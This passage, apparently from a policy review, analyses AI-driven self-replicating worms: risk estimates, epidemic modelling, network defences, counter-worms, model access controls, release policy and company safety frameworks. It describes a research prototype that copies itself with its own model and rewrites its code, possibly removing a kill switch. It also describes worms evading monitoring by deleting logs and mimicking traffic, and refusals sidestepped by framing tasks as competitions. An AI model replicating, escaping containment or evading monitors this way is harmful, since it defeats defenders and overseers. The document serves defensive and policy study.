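Many ordinary defences would still work against an AI-driven worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that segmenting networks, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching software still block the worm's paths.

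The two sides are mostly talking about different problems. An AI-driven worm changes little for the owner of a single machine, because it needs a weakness to get in, like any attacker, and removing that weakness keeps it out. But ending an outbreak across thousands of organisations is a fundamentally different problem from stopping ordinary malware, because there may be no single fix or kill switch that works everywhere.

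### What limits destructive worms

Halstead and Righetti argue that highly destructive worms are rare because they depend on what they call elite exploits. An elite exploit lets an attacker run any code on a remote machine with at least an administrator's rights. It needs no action from the victim and works on more than ten million systems. EternalBlue, the NSA exploit behind WannaCry, met all these conditions. About 400 million systems were vulnerable to it before Microsoft released a patch.

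Their main evidence is historical. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. Email filtering and automatic patching then made this much harder. In researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of major attacks, the only worms since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, and both appeared within three months of the leak of the EternalBlue exploit.

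Prices also suggest that ordinary hackers can't write elite exploits. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, while a program that encrypts or wipes a victim's files sells for about $1,000. If ordinary hackers could write elite exploits, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

But two worms are a small sample, and NotPetya fits the theory less well than WannaCry. CISA judged that, in most cases, NotPetya spread more effectively with stolen passwords than with its exploits. Halstead and Righetti note that it spread only within networks, which it had entered through the M.E.Doc update. A version without EternalBlue might therefore have done much the same damage. They also concede that an exploit alone is not enough. After the leak, no lone hacker is known to have produced a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most systems had the patch, and even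 WannaCry's state-backed makers left many errors in it.

Guan and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a model that can reason about publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes is enough to make a worm dangerous. Their prototype took over most of its test network through such weaknesses.

Both claims can be true because they concern different worms. A worm with fixed code tries the same few exploits on every machine, so at least one of those exploits has to work almost everywhere. An AI-driven worm can use a different weakness on each machine, and none of them has to be common. Suppose that 50 weaknesses each affect 1 percent of machines, with no overlap. A worm with an exploit for one of them can enter 1 percent of machines, while a worm that can exploit all 50 can enter half. The AI-driven worm takes longer on each machine, however, because it has to examine the machine and may need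 several attempts.

Halstead and Righetti studied only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release, and they say it is unclear whether elite exploits are strictly necessary. Their reviewers suggested that a worm might combine many weaker exploits, rely on some action by users, or change its code to get around defences. AI models might be able to support such worms before they can write elite exploits.

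The remaining disagreement is about how many real machines have a weakness that an AI-driven worm could both reach and exploit. The Toronto experiment cannot settle this, because its network was designed to be easy to attack and represented a single company. To do as much harm as NotPetya, a worm would have to get into many companies, and most companies protect internet-facing machines more carefully than those behind the firewall.

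### GovAI's estimate of the damage

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. These figures are rough, and in their detailed discussion they give a range of $3 billion to $10 billion for NotPetya. They found only one academic study of NotPetya's cost that explained its method, and that study started from losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They distrust the much larger sums often quoted for older worms, such as $67 billion for MyDoom in 2004, because nobody can check how the original sources calculated them.

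They also estimate that worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. This would have required only modest changes to the code, such as removing the check that let Hutchins stop WannaCry or the limits meant to keep NotPetya's damage within Ukraine. They add that the risk may be lower today because security has improved. All these figures leave out harm that is hard to express in money, so the 19,000 appointments that the English health service cancelled because of WannaCry count only so far as they had an economic cost.

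To estimate future damage, Halstead and Righetti divide potential attackers into five classes, from about a million hobbyists to the five or so most capable states. For each class they estimate the chance that it could build a destructive worm within a year and the chance that at least one member would be willing to release it. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack by that class. The expected damage from the first major attack in a year is then:

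Expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. States alone are enough to illustrate the calculation. Halstead and Righetti's central estimate is that leading states have a 95 percent chance of being able to build such a worm, and they put the chance that one would be willing to release it at 1 to 5 percent a year. For the next tier, which includes North Korea and Iran, their figures are 33 percent and 2 to 5 percent. Using the midpoint of each range, the annual chance of an attack is about 2.9 percent for leading states and 1.2 percent for the next tier, or about 4 percent combined. If an attack cost $10 billion, the expected damage would be about $400 million a year.

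Lone hackers add almost nothing to this total, because Halstead and Righetti put a lone hacker's chance of writing an elite exploit close to zero. But lone hackers released many of the early worms, and at least some would probably do so again. In the model, risk therefore rises sharply if AI lets people who are willing to release a worm write exploits that only states and a few specialised groups can write now.

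GovAI tested this with a scenario in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone with the best AI for three months, could develop an elite exploit. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. In this scenario, the expected damage from the first major attack rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, 8 of them experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, only 4 of them experts. In the AI scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled between the two waves. The median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to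 tens of billions of dollars. That total is higher than the model's figure partly because it covers every attack in the year.

The tripling is the figure most likely to be repeated, but the evidence for it is limited. Only the first wave of respondents answered that question. GovAI chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents first read a shortened version that left out the report's own estimates, and they had no chance to discuss their answers. Some of the disagreements were wide. The median expert gave a 1 percent chance that a team of ten experienced hackers could already write an elite exploit within a year, while the median superforecaster gave 25 percent.

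The model also treats all members of a class as equally able, and Halstead and Righetti say they would now include the number of attackers separately. Doing so could raise the estimated risk a great deal. Respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 moderately skilled lone hackers, so a quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, and one successful worm would be enough. The model may also overstate the risk, because it assumes that AI doesn't help defenders find and fix flaws first.

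None of these figures is an estimate for a worm like the Toronto prototype. Such a worm would probably spread more slowly than WannaCry and give defenders more time, which should reduce the damage. But it might also last much longer. Its maker could have it spread quietly and then destroy files on every infected machine on a set date, in which case the slow spread would help only defenders who found it before then.

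### What stronger models change

The survey took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in 2026. At the time of the survey, the best models were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. The median superforecaster expected GovAI's scenario to occur in 2029, and the median expert expected it in 2031. Halstead and Righetti write that both dates now look conservative. They do not think the scenario has occurred yet, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards is publicly available.

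Models became much better at developing exploits in 2026, with the arrival of Mythos. Halstead and Righetti have not examined Mythos's exploit abilities in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar strength, without safeguards, would make the scenario real.

The survey's baseline, which assumes that AI stops improving, is therefore out of date. But GovAI's scenario has not necessarily come about. It depends on how many moderately skilled hackers could, with a model's help, write an exploit that works on ten million systems, and the model's own skill at writing exploits is not enough to determine that number. A worm also cannot copy Mythos itself, because Anthropic keeps the weights private.

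### Use outside laboratories

There appears to be no public report of an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory. Shai-Hulud, which spread in September 2025 through npm, a public library of JavaScript code, was a conventional worm. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages, following steps its maker had fixed in advance.

People use AI to attack real organisations, and Anthropic considers AI more dangerous when used throughout an attack than when used only to write exploits. If so, a risk model that focuses on elite exploits will miss part of the harm.

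Some of the cases Anthropic reports bear on GovAI's argument about who can write exploits. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, one involved a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry", and AI has removed the skill advantage that state-backed hackers had over lone criminals. This suggests that writing exploits is becoming less of a bottleneck, though an exploit can be useful to a criminal even if it affects far fewer systems than the ten million in GovAI's standard.

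The lack of reported AI-driven worms is only weak evidence that none exists. A company hit by one might see several break-ins by different methods and mistake them for the work of separate attackers. The surest sign would be a language model or harness that nobody at the company had installed, but investigators would have to know to look for it.

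## Slowing and stopping an outbreak

A worm outbreak grows when infected machines infect others faster than defenders can clean them. The equations epidemiologists use for contagious diseases also describe this growth, so defenders can use them to work out how quickly they have to act.

### The epidemic model

The standard model follows I, the number of infected machines, out of N machines that the worm could infect:

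dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

The rate of spread, β, is how many machines one infected machine infects per day at the start of an outbreak. The clean-up rate, γ, is the share of infected machines that defenders clean each day, so a machine stays infected for 1/γ days on average. The factor (1 − I/N) slows the growth as the worm runs out of clean targets.

Early in an outbreak, when I is tiny compared with N, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − γ. It shrinks only if γ exceeds β, which means defenders clean the average infected machine before it infects another.

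Suppose, for illustration, that a worm doubles every three days when nobody removes it. Its β is ln 2 ÷ 3, or 0.231 a day, so defenders must detect and remove infections within an average of 1 ÷ 0.231 = 4.3 days. Defenders had far less time against older worms. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. By the same calculation, defenders had about 12 seconds, too little for any human response.

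Clean-up that is too slow to stop an outbreak still delays it. If defenders clean each machine after ten days on average, γ is 0.1 and the illustrative worm doubles every 5.3 days instead of every three. But the outbreak never ends, because the worm reinfects cleaned machines. The number of infections levels off when β(1 − I/N) equals γ, with a share of 1 − γ/β, or about 57 percent, of machines infected.

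This happens because, in the equation, a cleaned machine becomes vulnerable again, which is realistic for an AI-driven worm that can return through a different weakness. If defenders instead patch each cleaned machine so that it becomes immune, the outbreak peaks with about 20 percent of machines infected and then dies out, but about 86 percent still catch the worm at some point. Patching before the worm arrives helps much more. If about 57 percent of machines are immune from the start, the outbreak cannot grow, even though clean-up still takes ten days.

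The model simplifies by assuming that any infected machine can reach any other and that the rates never change. The Toronto prototype's spread looked more like a straight line than an exponential curve at first, though a network of 33 machines is too small to show how a large outbreak would grow. Chance also affects how fast a worm spreads. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reported 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001. After four hours the worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, but at least 80 percent in the worst 5 percent of runs.

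### The available tools

| Tool | Who controls it | What it needs | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Software vendors and machine owners | A known flaw | Reduces N |
| Segmentation and repeated authentication | Each organisation | Control of its own network | Limits the machines each copy can reach |
| Behavioural detection | Security staff and security firms | Recognisable activity | Raises γ |
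| Kill switches, seized domains and servers | Researchers, police, hosting companies | A control point | Can bring β close to zero |
| Court-authorised removal | Police and courts | A warrant and a way to send commands to infected machines | Raises γ |
| Blocking by internet providers | Internet providers | A signature, or the addresses of infected machines | Lowers β |
| Device security rules | Legislators and regulators | Manufacturers within reach of the law | Reduces N over several years |

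### Patching

Organisations often have good reasons to delay a patch. When the Welchia worm struck in August 2003, the US Navy was still testing a patch that Microsoft had released a month earlier. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), faulty patches had caused the Navy trouble before, so it tested each one before installing it widely. Welchia slowed web services on 50,000 Navy computers almost to a standstill.

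The Navy had escaped Blaster, an earlier worm that exploited the same flaw, because its antivirus software detected Blaster. The software did not detect Welchia, and a signature became available only after Welchia had infected thousands of machines. Patching the flaw would have kept out both worms.

A patch is less effective against an AI-driven worm than against a conventional one. In the earlier example of a worm that can exploit 50 weaknesses, each on a different 1 percent of machines, patching one weakness everywhere reduces the share of machines the worm can enter from 50 to 49 percent. To make a machine immune, its owner has to remove every weakness the worm could find, including bad passwords and settings that no vendor can patch.

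Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders use similar AI methods to find weaknesses in their own networks first. They also want patch testing automated, the step that delayed the Navy.

### Segmentation and repeated authentication

Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only the others it needs. A "zero-trust" design also requires users and machines to prove their identity for every request, even inside the network.

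The US Marine Corps avoided the Welchia worm through accidental segmentation. It was due to share the Navy's network but had not finished moving to it, and one of its managers told Route Fifty that this had kept the worm out. Separating networks during an outbreak is more disruptive. The State Department isolated the network used by its visa screening system, which made the system unavailable for nine hours, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*. The department denied that Welchia had infected the system itself.

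Segmentation does not depend on which exploit a worm uses, so it should still work against an AI-driven worm. The Toronto network had no segmentation, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. A company could also stop ordinary office computers from connecting to its machines with graphics processors, which would cut off a worm's copies on the office computers from the model.

Dividing a network into segments might limit how far an AI-driven worm spreads without slowing it. Code Red, an older worm, tried random addresses, so hiding half of the vulnerable machines from it would have halved its rate of spread. An AI-driven worm spends much of its time working out how to attack each machine, so it might spread through one segment at its usual pace and stop only when it had no targets left there.

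Repeated authentication helps less if it relies on passwords alone. Copies of the Toronto prototype shared stolen login details, so a password found on one machine could give access to a second machine minutes later.

### Behavioural detection

Security software can detect malware by its behavior instead of its code. The Toronto prototype's copies behaved conspicuously. They called back over unusual network ports, added their own login keys to captured machines and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues consider these behaviors good targets for monitoring but warn that another attacker could have the model delete logs and imitate normal traffic.

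Many older worms were easy to notice because they flooded networks. Quiet malware can last much longer. The US Justice Department says that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government used PlugX to steal information, and that it infected thousands of computers whose owners typically did not know about it.

A cruder defence limits how quickly each computer can contact machines it has not contacted before. Moore and colleagues note that this could slow an ordinary worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer used it. The limit would probably do little against an AI-driven worm, which contacts fewer machines and studies each one for longer.

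False alarms make it risky to automate the response. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, put the best worm detectors of the time at just over one false alarm a day. A person can dismiss a false alarm in minutes, but a system that disconnects machines automatically may shut down a hospital's records over one. Only an automatic response could have been fast enough against Slammer, but people have time to check an alarm when a worm takes days to double.

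### Kill switches and seized servers

Registering one domain stopped WannaCry. Botnets, networks of hijacked computers that take orders from an operator, have a similar weakness in the servers that send those orders, but taking down the servers does not always end the botnet. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), of the security firm Check Point, report that several companies took down 94 percent of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020. Check Point still found more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months, and TrickBot was the most common malware family in three of them.

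The Toronto design has no such server, and Guan and colleagues say copies that survive a partial clean-up can reinfect the machines that defenders have cleaned.

A kill switch inside the worm's code would also be unreliable. The prototype sometimes rewrote its code after a failed attack, so it could remove such a switch, perhaps without identifying it as one. The Toronto team therefore put all its containment controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them.

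The copies may still share a weakness in how they coordinate. In the prototype, they reserve targets so that no two attack the same machine, and they skip machines that another copy has already taken. Defenders who captured a copy might learn to fake these signals and make clean machines look infected. Whether this worked would depend on how carefully the worm's maker designed the copies to check one another's messages.

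### Court-authorised clean-up

Police can remove malware from private computers without asking each owner first, if a court allows it. Three operations show what this takes.

The Emotet botnet spread through email and installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how police gained access to its servers in January 2021 and identified about 1.6 million infected computers. Police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine Emotet update. The file cut each computer off from the botnet but left any other malware in place.

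On 25 April 2021 the police removed Emotet from all the infected computers they could reach, but it was back by November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that the TrickBot botnet, which had survived its own takedown, was installing new versions of Emotet on machines it already controlled.

The second operation concerned Microsoft Exchange, a program that organisations use to run their email. In early 2021 hackers exploited zero-day flaws in Exchange to install web shells (scripts for controlling a server remotely) on thousands of machines. More groups did the same after Microsoft disclosed the flaws and released a patch in March. Hundreds of web shells remained at the end of that month, and in April the Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had removed one group's remaining web shells. The FBI sent a command through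 each web shell that made the server delete the shell. The FBI did not patch the flaws or search for other malware, so a cleaned server could still be open to attack.

The third targeted PlugX. The French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the infected computers in September 2023, and French police had taken control of the system by July 2024, as Courthouse News reported. The FBI tested PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, and used the command to remove the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

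In each case police used a channel that the hackers had built to control their victims' machines. A worm that works without an operator does not need such a channel. To clean a machine without its owner's help, police would then have to break in through a weakness, as the worm did, and the worm may have fixed that weakness after getting in.

These operations were also too slow for a worm that doubles every three days. The Exchange clean-up came about six weeks after Microsoft announced the flaws, and the PlugX operation ended 16 months after Sekoia found the server. Courts could approve warrants in advance or issue them faster, but a US warrant would not cover machines in other countries.

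### Blocking by internet providers

Internet providers can drop a worm's traffic before it reaches new targets. Moore and colleagues simulated this for Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. They compared blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any traffic that contains the worm's signature.

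Networks that relied on blacklisting had to block each infected machine within 20 minutes to keep infections to 1 percent of vulnerable machines over the first day. Content filtering gave them two hours to respond, because one signature works against every copy.

The 20-minute limit follows from the epidemic model. A machine infected with Code Red tried 10 random addresses a second, out of about 4.3 billion, and 360,000 of those addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. It therefore found a vulnerable machine about every 4.3 billion ÷ (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. An infected machine that was blocked sooner than that infected fewer than one other machine on average.

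Fast blocking worked only if it also covered nearly all of the internet. When three quarters of networks filtered traffic at their own borders within two hours, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest providers kept it below 5 percent, since most traffic between other networks passes through theirs. But a worm ten times as fast as Code Red infected at least 18 percent of machines even when the 100 largest providers filtered almost instantly. It spread along the 0.3 percent of routes they did not cover.

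Content filtering would be less useful against an AI-driven worm. Moore and colleagues assumed that a worm's code stays the same. If every copy looked different, each would need its own signature, and filtering would work no better than blacklisting. A filter might still recognise the harness, which the copies share, unless the worm encrypted it in transit.

Blacklisting, however, becomes more practical as worms get slower. For the illustrative worm, the limit is 4.3 days instead of 20 minutes. Blacklisting would not help inside a company, where the Toronto prototype spread, because internal traffic never reaches the provider.

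Providers may also be reluctant to act. In *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, one contributor wrote that providers generally see worms as a "capacity planning" issue and cannot fix their customers' computers. A provider that blocks an infected machine also risks cutting off a paying customer, sometimes by mistake.

### Security rules for connected devices

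Cheap cameras, routers and TV boxes often have weak security, and their owners rarely update them. In 2016 the Mirai malware hijacked hundreds of thousands of such devices by trying a short list of default passwords. Governments have since begun to regulate how manufacturers design and support these devices.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024. Manufacturers must also say how long they will provide security updates, though they can choose a short period. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix flaws and supply updates during a product's support period. Under the law as adopted in 2024, most of its requirements apply from December 2027.

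These rules would help against AI-driven worms as much as against older malware, because a device without a default password is harder for either to enter. But the rules apply to new products, and people keep old devices for years. Off-brand TV boxes are also among the products most likely to reach buyers without meeting them.

### Counter-worms and defensive agents

A counter-worm breaks into vulnerable machines to patch them or to remove another worm. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a way to turn a captured worm into one that disinfects the machines the original infected. They found it effective in simulations based on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, though they acknowledged important limitations.

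Welchia had already disrupted networks far more than Blaster did, as Weaver and Ellis point out. It removed Blaster from the machines it entered and installed Microsoft's patch, which led some people to consider it helpful, but it searched for new targets so aggressively that it clogged networks. It also left a back door on each machine, and Weaver and Ellis suspect that its author patched machines mainly to keep competitors out.

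They also simulated a race between a malicious worm and an equally fast counter-worm on a network with 300,000 vulnerable machines. They released the counter-worm when the malicious worm had infected only 30 machines, but in the median run the counter-worm saved fewer than 3 percent of the vulnerable machines. Even if both worms were released at the same moment, the counter-worm would save only about half. Slowing both worms equally would not change these results, because the outcome depends on the malicious worm's lead in generations, not hours.

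They also object that a mistake in a counter-worm's code could damage machines its author never meant to touch, and that breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive. If a foreign government's counter-worm damaged a state's computers, that state might treat the damage as an attack.

AI has revived the idea. In *Import AI 467*, in August 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to the Toronto experiment by suggesting that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Attackers often close the flaw they came in through, which shuts out a counter-worm like Welchia that uses the same exploit, but an AI agent might find another way in.

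It would also be harder to control. Welchia caused damage even though its code was fixed and its author could have tested it. Nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent might do on a stranger's computer. Clark makes the suggestion only in passing and does not say who would authorise the agents or be responsible for their mistakes.

Agents that work only where the owner has allowed them avoid most of these problems. Weaver and Ellis made a similar case for patch-management software, which lets an administrator update every machine in an organisation. It reaches only the intended machines and can be faster than a worm because it does not have to search for them. Guan and colleagues likewise propose adapting their prototype to find and repair weaknesses. However, such an agent would need extensive rights on many machines, so an attacker who took it over could use it to spread malware,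 as NotPetya's makers did with M.E.Doc's updates.

### Why slow spread helps defenders

Every worm has to reach another machine, get into it and run there. Segmenting networks, requiring strong authentication and fixing vulnerabilities make those steps harder, whether a person or a language model chose the attack. Content signatures, kill switches and commands that police send to infected machines are less dependable because they rely on features that a worm's maker can leave out.

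Most of the remaining defences are slow to put in place, so the worm's speed matters a great deal. Moore and colleagues report that patching most of the machines vulnerable to Code Red took 16 days, and that thousands were still unpatched after six weeks. Patching at that pace was useless during an outbreak that peaked within a day. A worm that doubled every three days would grow about fortyfold in 16 days, so an equally slow response could still protect most machines if it began early.

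Starting early also keeps the work manageable. The illustrative worm would infect about 1,000 machines in its first 30 days and about a million in 60. If defenders then cleaned each machine within two days on average, the outbreak would halve every 2.6 days, and an outbreak of 1,000 machines would be almost gone in a month. But defenders would have to clean half of all infected machines each day. At first, that would be about 500 machines a day if they started on day 30, but about 500,000 if they started on day 60, too many for any response team to clean by hand.

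Defenders cannot rely on AI-driven worms staying slow. Guan and colleagues expect better hardware and more efficient models to speed them up. A slow worm may also be harder to notice, and the 4.3 days include the time before anyone notices it. If owners took two weeks on average to discover the worm, γ could not exceed about 0.07 a day, and the outbreak would keep growing even if they removed every copy as soon as they found it.

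## Controls on the models and platforms a worm depends on

Network defences act on infected machines and the connections between them. An AI worm also needs a language model, and anyone who controls that model may be able to stop the worm without access to the infected machines. Whether anyone has that control depends on where the model runs.

### Who could cut off the model

| Source of the worm's reasoning | Who could cut it off | How quickly |
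|---|---|---|
| A commercial model, through the attacker's own account | The provider | Almost at once after noticing the account |
| A commercial model, through stolen accounts | The provider or each account's owner | Almost at once for each account, but the worm may steal more |
| An open-weight model on captured machines | The owners of those machines, each for their own | Days or weeks |
| The victims' own AI agents | The agents' owners, the makers of the agent software and the model providers | At once for one agent, much longer for all of them |

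Closing an account is easy, so most of the delay comes from noticing the misuse. OpenAI's rules for its own research, which do not cover customers' accounts, give an idea of how fast a provider can aim to respond. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags suspicious activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Once someone gives the order, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Even a response ten times slower than these would be quick enough against a worm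 that doubles every three days.

Stolen accounts are harder to deal with. Software that uses a commercial model identifies itself with a secret key, and a worm could collect these keys from the machines it captures. Guan and colleagues point to a flaw found in OpenClaw in 2026 that let attackers steal such keys. A provider that closes a stolen account also cuts off the customer who owns it. But the provider still receives all the worm's requests, whichever account it uses. Copies with the same harness may send similarly worded requests, which the provider can search for.

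Nobody has this overview of an open-weight model running on captured machines. In most successful Palisade runs, the agent copied the weights from the attacking machine. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face could block those downloads, but the agent could copy the weights instead. The hardware has no single owner either. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors in four years, and that most have enough memory for their prototype's model.

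### What safeguards on commercial models can stop

Guan and colleagues argue that AI providers' safeguards, even perfect ones, would be "structurally irrelevant" to stopping a worm like theirs. The prototype sends no requests to AI companies, so they have no requests to refuse or limit and no account to close. To make this point, the team kept the worm from using any keys or cloud accounts it might find on captured machines.

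Refusals built into an open-weight model are little help either, because an attacker can remove them by retraining and they are erratic anyway. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.5-122B refused none of 114 runs against the second target but 78 percent of those at the third stage. Air and colleagues got around refusals by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

The Toronto argument is about a finished worm that brings its own model. Guan and colleagues accept that if providers' safeguards are imperfect, a future worm could use stolen keys and cloud accounts to rely less on captured graphics processors. Good safeguards would prevent this, so the worm would still need to capture machines with graphics processors, which are fairly scarce in most networks.

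Safeguards on commercial models can also matter before a worm is released. The prototype's harness took a team of specialists to build. A less skilled attacker might ask a commercial model to write one, and a refusal could delay or prevent the worm. Once the worm is running on an open-weight model, the commercial provider can no longer intervene.

### Testing before release

Because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, it has to find out beforehand what people could do with them. A company that sells access to a closed model can still add safeguards later or withdraw the model.

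Guan and colleagues argue that many earlier tests used simple harnesses and isolated tasks, and so underestimated models. One assessment they cite placed all 17 models in its lowest risk band for cyberattacks. The Toronto worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025. Guan and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model together with the kind of harness an attacker would build.

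For worms, such a test would need to check whether the model can install a working copy of itself on an unfamiliar machine and turn a newly published flaw into a successful attack. Even a good test shows only the minimum a model can do, because people keep improving models and harnesses after release. In another study that Guan and colleagues cite, eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, or the equivalent, improved a 32-billion-parameter model's hacking performance by more than 40 percent.

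### Staged release and a head start for defenders

A developer whose model does well on such tests can limit who uses it or what it will do, rather than publish the weights or shelve the model. Halstead and Righetti report that Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic then released Fable, a version with strong safeguards against hacking, to the public. In June 2026 the company suspended Fable for all users after a US export-control directive, which it could not have done if people had already downloaded the weights. *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders more capable models and applies stricter controls to the most powerful ones.

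Early access to a model can help defenders a great deal. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to about a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla had fixed in the previous year.

GovAI's survey compared three policies for a model that could help moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits:

- **Open release.** Anyone can download the model, and it refuses nothing.
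- **Safeguarded closed release.** The developer keeps the weights, trains the model to refuse requests for exploits and guards against attempts to trick it. Its security would probably stop an individual hacker who made a moderate effort to steal the weights.
- **A head start for defenders.** For four months the public gets only the safeguarded version, while four large software companies and three groups of vetted security testers use one without refusals. The developer then publishes the weights.

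The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the second and third policies would make a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage less likely than it would be under open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect.

Respondents thought safeguards on a closed model would mainly hinder less skilled attackers. A provider can look for suspicious patterns of use, but it may struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate researcher. Many respondents also worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service.

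They mainly worried that a four-month head start might be too short, because defenders have so many systems to protect and might not know which flaws to fix first. Some added that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model indefinitely.

A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Halstead and Righetti cite Anthropic's report that Mythos wrote exploit code for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available. A programme that produces hundreds of patches will therefore reveal hundreds of flaws to anyone with a similar model, and machines whose owners are slow to install updates may be less safe than before.

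The survey question was about worms with elite exploits. A head start would probably help less against a worm like the Toronto prototype, because it used weaknesses that owners could already have fixed without a better model.

### The case for open weights

Refusals and restricted access hold back defenders as well as attackers, as Halstead and Righetti acknowledge. Vetting schemes tend to start with large organisations, so the maintainers of a small but widely used program may not get access. With an open-weight model, anyone can search their own systems for weaknesses without asking a provider's permission. A hospital can run the model on its own hardware and keep the results private. Open weights also let outsiders study the threat. Without them, the Toronto and Palisade teams could not have tested worms that carry their own model.

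Withholding one model also achieves little if a similar one is already available. No future release policy can recall the model that the Toronto worm used. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* predicts that AI with advanced hacking abilities will "almost certainly" become available worldwide as competitors catch up and open alternatives improve. If so, keeping weights private mainly delays the spread of these abilities.

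The argument against open release is that attackers benefit sooner. An attacker can use a new exploit the same day, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to wait for a patch and then for thousands of owners to install it. Halstead and Righetti conclude that nobody yet knows which policy is best, because it is unclear how AI will change the balance between attack and defence. The case for withholding weights is strongest for a model that writes exploits much better than any that people can already download, and weak for a small model that only matches those.

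### Self-replication in company safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework that lists which model abilities call for stronger safeguards. Earlier versions of both frameworks gave self-replication more prominence.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" is now only a research category, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines as an area that could pose a risk of severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Air and colleagues note that, in practice, the ability to replicate no longer delays a release. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a company cannot protect itself by preparing only for dangers it can describe in detail, especially when the danger is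 autonomous replication.

Anthropic's policy changed similarly. Air and colleagues report that it originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, in October 2024, reduced autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in February 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, reaching version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July.

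OpenAI still covers worms indirectly, through its rules on hacking ability. In September 2026 it rated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A worm can manage with far less hacking ability, as the Toronto prototype did by copying itself and retrying after failures, so a threshold based only on hacking ability can miss a model that is mediocre at breaking in but good at replicating.

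OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. However, no revision can make the framework apply to another developer's models, and the worms that are hardest to cut off run on models that neither company made.

### What the laws require

| Law | Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
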